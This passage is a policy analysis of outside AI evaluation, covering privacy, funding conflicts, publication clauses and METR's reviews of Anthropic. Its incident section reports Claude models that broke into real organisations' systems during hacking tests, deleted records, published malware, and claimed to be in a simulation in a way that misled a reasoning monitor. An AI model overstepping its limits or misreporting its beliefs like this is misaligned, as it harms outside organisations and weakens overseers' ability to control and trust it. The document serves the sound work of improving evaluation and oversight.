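Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in terms of sets. Each side has private information, P, and needs some information from the other, R. Let M stand for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. Both sides have a problem when:

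P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator might need to see the model's internals, for example. The developer seldom needs the test questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to read the evaluator's prompts, which contain the questions.

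A developer that knows the test could also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need software to detect the test. It could let outsiders test one version and release another. Giving every version a unique identifier would help outsiders check whether the released version is the one they tested, and need not reveal anything about the model's design.

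Most outside evaluators reach the model through the developer's own servers, so they have to trust the developer not to record their questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says it uses settings that store nothing, Google and xAI say they neither log nor keep test data, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. The EU Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing test data without the evaluators' express permission. But evaluators may be unable to verify any of this. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from OpenAI.

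Bucknall and colleagues consider three remedies:

- A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.
- Cryptography could let one side prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Existing proposals protect the developer's model but let the developer see the whole evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a developer is not recording questions.
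- Secure hardware could run the test in a sealed part of a chip. In an early demonstration, this worked only for a fixed benchmark and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to become faster and less cumbersome before developers can rely on them at scale. The tools seem especially unsuitable for red teamers, who have to improvise.

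Evaluators also have a good reason to share their methods with developers. When METR tested one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic's staff realised afterwards that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information instead, and that some duplicated work is acceptable in exchange for independence. An evaluator could keep most of its independence and still get most of the developer's help by running its secret questions first and then sharing its methods with the developer's staff.

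### When test models attacked real systems

Hurel and colleagues focused on people who misuse their access and mostly set aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months after their report, it became clear that a test can also endanger uninvolved people.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a security testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs. In each test, Claude was told to find hidden information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access. But the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

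| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
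| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It said it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It stopped once it realised they were real, but in most reruns it carried on |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has reported noticing the attacks as they happened. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By then the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Greg Casar (Casar, 2026). He asked who was responsible for checking the logs and whether anyone at either company had seen unusual network traffic, a question he said Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered. The State of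 AI reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either.

The fourth incident took even longer to find. It happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them only in August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

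The way the two companies divided the work made the mistake easy to miss. Irregular built the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic supplied a model without hacking safeguards, told the model it had no internet access, and had the transcripts that could have revealed the problem. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Irregular was running its own investigation.

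Irregular was in the best position to close the connection, but Anthropic could have checked it before switching off the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues' list of precautions would not have settled which company was responsible for the connection. They assign every technical control to the developer, which does not fit a test that runs in the evaluator's environment.

Anthropic also changed its view of how much the models were to blame. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

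These breaches were also rare enough for a short test to miss. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run had the same chance of a breach, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures are only a rough guide because the chance varied between runs, with four of the six affected runs attacking the same target.

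In another incident that summer, Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. AISI ran the test environment and reported the incident itself on 4 August. Some tests need internet access, so evaluators can't always close the connection and must instead control what the model does online.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading labs to announce a pause in training that summer, according to Nolan (2026).

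Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those involving third parties. Anthropic has since built a monitor for its own tests that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved its riskiest hacking tests to more strongly isolated systems.

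Outside hacking tests have resumed under new rules. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.
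- The evaluator checks that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to go beyond its limits.
- The prompt says what the model may and may not do. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be wrong.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends the test if the model goes out of bounds.

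These rules address what went wrong in the four incidents, where none of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack and all of them wrongly stated that it was offline. But the rules take time to follow, and the evaluator can't check the environment without the model, so a team with only four business days could spend much of the test following them.

A monitor can also fail if it relies too much on what the model writes. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims led it to treat the incident as a simulation. Evaluators should therefore check network traffic separately from what the model writes.

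### Security terms to settle in the contract

Hurel and colleagues recommend several contract terms to protect the developer, including limits on how long access lasts and a duty to destroy data afterwards. The 2026 incidents suggest that a contract should also protect outsiders and make clear who checks what. Before testing starts, the two sides should agree on the following:

- The contract should list each kind of access, give the exact version of the model and require the developer to announce any change to it. Employee-level access needs further rules of its own.
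- The testing period should start only after the evaluator has checked the environment. If the developer replaces the model partway through, the evaluator should get more time.
- One named person should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, and someone from the other side should check. If the test needs the internet, the contract should name the systems that the model may contact.
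- The contract should say who watches the model and the network logs, including at night. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than 30 hours. Either side should be able to stop a test immediately.
- The developer should not record or study the evaluator's questions without permission. But if nobody keeps records, nobody can investigate an incident later. The evaluator could store encrypted logs for a fixed period, such as a year, and open them only under agreed conditions.
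- The evaluator should pass a security check before it gets access. Its accounts should expire automatically, and it should delete the developer's data once the period for keeping logs is over.
- Each side should have a fixed number of hours to report a leak, an escape or a newly discovered dangerous ability to the other. The contract should also say who warns any organisation that the model has attacked.

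The last term to settle is who pays for any damage. Hurel and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over research done in good faith. This protects the evaluator only from the developer. An outside company that loses data could still sue either of them, so the contract should say how they would share the cost and whether the evaluator needs insurance.

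## Paying evaluators and handling business ties

Developers often pay part of the salaries and computing costs of the outside evaluators who test their models, which gives the evaluators a reason not to displease them. Refusing payment helps, but an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

Business ties can influence even an evaluator who would never take a bribe. Suppose an evaluator has a worrying result and can report it either bluntly or gently. Let V be the value of its relationship with the developer, and p the extra chance that the developer ends the relationship after a blunt report. Let R be what the evaluator would lose if people found out that it had gone easy on the developer, and q the chance that they do. The gentle report pays when:

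p × V > q × R

If an evaluator's relationship with a developer is worth $2 million and a blunt report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, the report's expected cost is $600,000. If a gentle report carries a 5% chance that the evaluator is caught softening its findings and loses $5 million in other work, the expected cost is $250,000. These numbers are invented, and many evaluators care about honesty for its own sake. But even if nobody does the calculation, the pressure can influence small decisions, such as whether to spend another week on a suspicious result or whether to call a finding "serious" or "notable".

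### How each tie can bend a result

Fees most threaten an evaluator's independence when it hopes for repeat business. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. That removes the direct incentive to report favourable results, but the company can still hire someone else next time. CNBC (2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, imagining an auditor with an unfavourable report who wonders, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one, but most AI evaluators are small and have only a few frontier developers to work for.

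Free computing credits can also create a conflict of interest, because they can support an evaluator's other work as well as the model runs needed for testing. METR uses free tokens (the units in which developers sell model use) for its research, engineering and evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several developers provide it even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. An evaluator that lost its credits would have to buy access or do less research.

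Equity gives an evaluator a direct stake in the developer's success. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave AI companies to become assessors often cannot sell their shares for some time. An assessor who owned a thousandth of one percent of a company worth $1 trillion would have $10 million in shares, and a damaging report just before the company went public could reduce their value.

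An evaluator's staff might also want jobs at the developer. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who later join the firms they used to oversee. The prospect of a job could make testers tougher or more lenient. Finding a serious flaw may impress the people who hire, but publicly embarrassing a future employer is riskier than quietly helping it. Higher pay at evaluators makes such a move less tempting. METR describes its base salaries in *Careers* as competitive with those at top AI labs, though AI companies can also offer shares.

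Shared donors and social circles are harder to deal with. Many evaluators and safety researchers at AI companies know each other, and some have worked together. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. These connections help evaluators understand what developers are doing, but may make them reluctant to accuse friends of carelessness. They could also make models look more dangerous than they are, because people who share a strong belief that AI is dangerous may be too quick to accept evidence for it.

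David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but that does not fully answer a complaint about investors. For example, METR acknowledges support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of the money that fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't show that Tallinn has influenced any METR report, but readers of METR's work on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about it.

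An evaluator's other business with a client can be worth more than the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Research on whether such incentives bias financial auditors is mixed. Koivula and Tlaie write that it shows a systematic bias in management's favour, but *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between fees for other services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

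An evaluator with no other ties to a developer still depends on it for future access. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. If a developer stopped inviting METR, money from donors could not restore its access. In the formula above, V is large even when the fee is zero.

To protect trade secrets, developers and evaluators have considered barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This could make this dependence worse if the rule covered whole organisations, because a small evaluator might have only one developer to work with and would lose all its work with developers if the two fell out. An organisation could still work with several developers if the rule covered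 only individual employees.

### Taking money or refusing it

METR refuses payment from AI companies, while Apollo Research accepts it. METR also refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Barnes earlier described a less strict policy, under which METR was open to donations from developers' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR has committed to disclose in its reports on companies any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

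Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair income from their work, as they do in established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.

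OpenAI accommodates both policies because assessors can decline the money or free model use it offers. Letting each assessor choose is sensible, but readers then need to know what each one accepted.

Refusing fees protects an evaluator's reputation better than accepting them, but not every evaluator can attract enough donations to work without them. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists based at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the group committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work on tests that developers could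 use before release, according to RAND (2024).

METR's main problem now seems to be hiring researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough of them despite the money it has raised. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. At an illustrative cost of $500,000 per person per year, $71 million would fund 50 people for almost three years.

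For-profit evaluators can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a startup that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, CNBC reports. Investment reduces a startup's immediate need for fees from developers. But investors eventually want a return, and if AI companies are the best customers, the startup will have a reason to please those companies.

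### FrontierMath: a funder with access to the test

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. OpenAI paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. The contract kept this arrangement secret at first.

| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch published the benchmark and reported that leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. It did not mention OpenAI's funding. |
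| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention OpenAI's access to the problems. |
| January 2025 | A contractor for Epoch complained on the online forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch then confirmed OpenAI's access. |
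| April 2025 | Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself and got a score of about 10%. |

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

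Outsiders could not tell how far to trust o3's score, because OpenAI had been able to prepare for the test. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but this was weak protection because the company benefited from a high score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. o3 scored lower when Epoch tested it in April, but this is not proof of training, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems.

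Epoch created a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could check OpenAI's results independently. When it added a harder tier of problems in 2025, it kept 20 of them from OpenAI altogether. It also promised to give contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start.

The holdout set was the most useful change for anyone reading a score. If a model did much better on problems its developer had seen than on similar problems the developer hadn't seen, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the developer had tuned the model to the test. Disclosure only gives readers a reason to be careful, but it was still important to the mathematicians, some of whom might not have agreed to write problems for OpenAI. Epoch could have had both protections from the beginning by insisting on them before taking the money.

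### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is at least 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre.

Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

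Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty examines. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have a harder time selling it, and Faculty's staff would understand this without being told.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and that it should refuse any reward that depends on its findings.

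As quoted, these conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture for the evaluation, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The problem under these conditions is the companies' joint business group. The word "significant" in the letter leaves some room for argument, but a partnership that involves training 30,000 people is hard to call insignificant.

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives several reasons why Anthropic chose Accenture, including that the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice and would bring that perspective to the tests. This is a real advantage, but Accenture gained much of that experience by selling AI to businesses, so its qualification is hard to separate from its conflict of interest.

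Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by citing the work's "importance and urgency" and the lack of a settled system for funding evaluators. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, as it proposed in a June policy framework. The agreement is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

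The strongest argument for Accenture is probably its size. METR cannot hire fast enough, and a large consultancy can provide many people at once. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture also depends less on any one client than a small evaluator does. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that Accenture formed a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic. But if it evaluated OpenAI too, it would have the same kind of conflict there.

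On balance, the letter's signatories are right about this tie. Anthropic could have hired a large firm that did not sell Claude, or waited until Accenture had separated the two businesses. The tie matters less for work that others can repeat, such as a red-teaming result that METR or a government institute can reproduce. Faculty's judgement that Anthropic's managers take safety seriously would be much harder to check.

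If the arrangement continues, Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by making sure nobody who sells Claude decides the evaluators' pay or promotion. Each year, the companies could also publish the total value of their other business with each other, so readers can judge how much Accenture would lose by angering Anthropic.

### Who should pay

Each way of funding evaluators gives somebody leverage over them, and some would not raise enough money.

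| Who pays | Who gains leverage | Would the money be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, which can change evaluators | Yes, for the tests that developers want |
| Philanthropists | Donors, who choose the topics they support | Enough for a few respected nonprofits |
| Government | Ministers and legislators | It varies: Britain spends about eight times as much as the US |
| A pooled levy on developers | Whoever manages the pool | Yes, at a very low rate |
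| Insurers | Insurers, which can raise prices or refuse cover | Not yet, because there is no established market |

Developers can easily afford to pay for evaluations, and a legal duty to commission them would stop developers from cancelling them altogether. Illinois has chosen this approach. From January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law will give auditors steady work, but developers could still favour lenient ones.

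Licensing, which Fathom promotes, is one way to limit this. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators dependent on large developers for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors, though someone still has to find and remove the careless ones.

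Philanthropic funding removes evaluators' direct financial tie to developers. However, donors may lose interest or prefer to fund work on dramatic risks over routine checks, and some may have invested in AI companies. METR has many donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, so it depends less on any one of them. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Few other evaluators are well known enough to attract such a range of funders.

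A government institute depends on politicians for funding rather than on developers as customers. Politicians may want tougher tests after a scandal and easier ones when they hope to attract AI companies. Multi-year budgets and a legal right to publish without a minister's approval would help reduce this pressure.

A pooled levy would make developers fund evaluations without each one paying its own evaluator directly. If three developers with annual revenues of $50 billion each contributed 0.1% of revenue, the pool would collect $150 million a year. A levy based on revenue would also spare small developers a large fixed cost. The hard part is deciding who manages the pool, because developers could jointly favour undemanding evaluators if they ran it themselves. The managers should therefore be independent of the developers and should choose who evaluates each company.

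Insurers have an unusual reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie take Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, as a model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first TÜV. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on independent verification, would create a market that eventually includes insurers.

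Insurers could fund some useful testing of AI models, but not the tests for the worst catastrophes. As more AI agents break into company databases, an insurer could probably learn to price the damage, but it could not learn to price an AI-enabled pandemic this way, or pay for one. Insurers would also concentrate on harms for which their clients are legally liable, and might not share what they learned with competitors.

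### The evidence from Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from a two-year trial of pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the existing rules, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, who sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

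The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned 473 plants either to continue as before or to join a new system, with roughly half in each group. The new system made several changes at once:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a friendly one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
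- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

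Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduced p, the extra chance of losing work after a blunt report, while back-checks increased q, the chance of getting caught. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each would have achieved alone.

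The 80% figure is not a reliable guide to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, false reports were routine and fees were often too low to pay for honest work. AI evaluators publish some of their methods and depend on their reputations among researchers, so they probably start out much more honest and have less room to improve. Their mistakes are also more likely to come from too little effort or poor interpretation than from invented numbers.

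Back-checks would be harder in AI too. An engineer can measure the same pollutant from a chimney again, but no similar instrument can measure whether a model would deceive its developer, and two careful evaluators could disagree without either being biased. A second team can still re-run a fixed set of hacking tasks, re-grade a sample of answers or read the same transcripts. Developers would have to keep the exact version of the model available for this, since a later version might behave differently.

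Random assignment needs a supply of qualified evaluators. Gujarat's auditors were interchangeable because they all did roughly the same job, but a biology specialist cannot replace a team that looks for scheming, and there may be only two or three suitable organisations for each kind of test. A lottery among three evaluators would still prevent the developer from rewarding the most lenient one, as long as the developer could not remove anyone from the list. However, the lottery might pick a team that has no time or already has business with the developer, and excluding that team would leave hardly anyone to choose from.

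Gujarat's plants were also legally required to let auditors in, and the regulator could punish polluters. An American AI developer can usually refuse to admit an evaluator. When it can, an evaluator paid from a central pool still has to worry about losing access, though not about losing fees.

A partial version could start before the supply of evaluators grows. Developers would still choose their main evaluator, but would pay into a pool run by an independent manager. After each evaluation, the manager would select a few important results at random and pay a second team to repeat them. The second team would need only a few days and a narrow set of skills, so more organisations could do it. The main evaluator would not know in advance which results the second team would check, and the developer would have to agree to the second team's access before testing began.

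## Agreeing what evaluators may publish and whom they may talk to

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer usually has to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it sees anything secret. That agreement and the accompanying contract largely determine what the public learns from the evaluation. They also affect which employees the evaluator can question and how freely those employees answer.

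### What the publication clauses do

A confidentiality clause forbids the evaluator from revealing what it learns from the developer. Few companies would show outsiders an unreleased model without one. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on a nonpublic model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. A clause is too broad if it covers everything the evaluator learns on the job, because it then also covers any dangerous behaviour the evaluator discovers. A safer clause lists what is confidential, such as the model's architecture, and explicitly excludes the evaluator's findings about risk.

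Advance review lets the developer read and comment on a draft, and the developer can influence the report even without a veto. The developer's staff can correct a misread log or spot a sentence that would help an attacker, but they can also argue about tone. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the attack on Hugging Face in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

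A redaction right lets the developer remove passages. METR once reworded a minor criticism of Claude Opus 4.6 because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training. A competitor might have used that information, and METR could make the criticism without it. Redaction does more damage when the confidential information is the evidence for a concern. The evaluator may then have to publish the concern without that evidence, which makes it easy to dismiss.

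An approval right lets the developer block the whole report. This could prevent a leak if an inexperienced evaluator doesn't recognise a secret, but redaction can deal with most such cases. Approval rights can also mislead the public about what evaluators are finding overall, even if every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those four. The public sees seven reports, one of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 40% to 14%.

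It is sensible to delay publishing a flaw if criminals could use it before the developer can fix it. But an open-ended right to delay is almost a veto, because the company can wait until the model has launched and nobody is interested any more. A contract can prevent this with a fixed limit, such as 90 days. Some findings need no delay. For example, criminals gain little from reading an evaluator's conclusion that a company's safety argument is weak.

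Finally, the evaluator may have a right to say that its report omits something. Saying so occasionally reveals a secret, for example by confirming that an unannounced model exists. Usually it does the developer very little harm, and without it readers will mistake a trimmed report for a complete one. The wording matters, because an evaluator that says it left out nothing "important to our conclusions" may still have left out facts that would interest readers with different questions.

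A developer can protect nearly all its legitimate secrets with the right to redact specific kinds of information and to delay publication for a short, fixed period. If the evaluator can also say what kind of material was removed, the right to approve the report gives the developer little more than the power to suppress criticism.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

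The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that evaluators may need information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

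Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with, but an evaluator is more likely than a supplier of office software to learn something the public urgently needs to know.

Anthropic replied that the claim about seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

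These replies do not clearly contradict Reuters' sources. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, which may have differed from those a few days earlier, and a company can exercise strict control through redactions alone. However, the sources were anonymous, and only one described the change by 8 October.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense for protecting secrets, but it is bad for independence because a newcomer that hopes to earn editorial freedom has good reason to avoid a harsh first report. Public promises also leave out details that matter in a contract, which is why more than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter. Besides the letter's conditions on money, they ask for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

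### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how these clauses work in practice. METR (2025) found that the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report were justified on balance. In 2026, METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents, both about Claude Opus 4.6.

The first was a report on sabotage, meaning actions a model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The second document was the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR began reviewing the section on 6 March and published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May.

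| | Sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | The risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low |
| What METR saw | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | A non-public supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey, plus material from the earlier review |
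| Redactions in Anthropic's document | Five | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence |
| Redactions in METR's review | One minor criticism, reworded | None |
| METR's verdict | It agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak | It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it |
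| Anthropic's response | It revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms | METR expected a correction, and dropped one significant and one minor criticism in an updated review |

METR judged the five redactions in the sabotage report by how much they covered, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have published some information in one of them with little harm.

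Anthropic's revision answered some of METR's criticisms but not the main ones. For example, METR dropped its objection that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a likely source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training could also produce them. But in its review of the revised report, METR still thought that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested, and that Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model could not do.

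Much of that evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In the sabotage review, METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. The section on automated research depended mainly on the same survey, so its flaws mattered more there. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%.

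Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, which METR learned from Anthropic in private correspondence and was able to publish. METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

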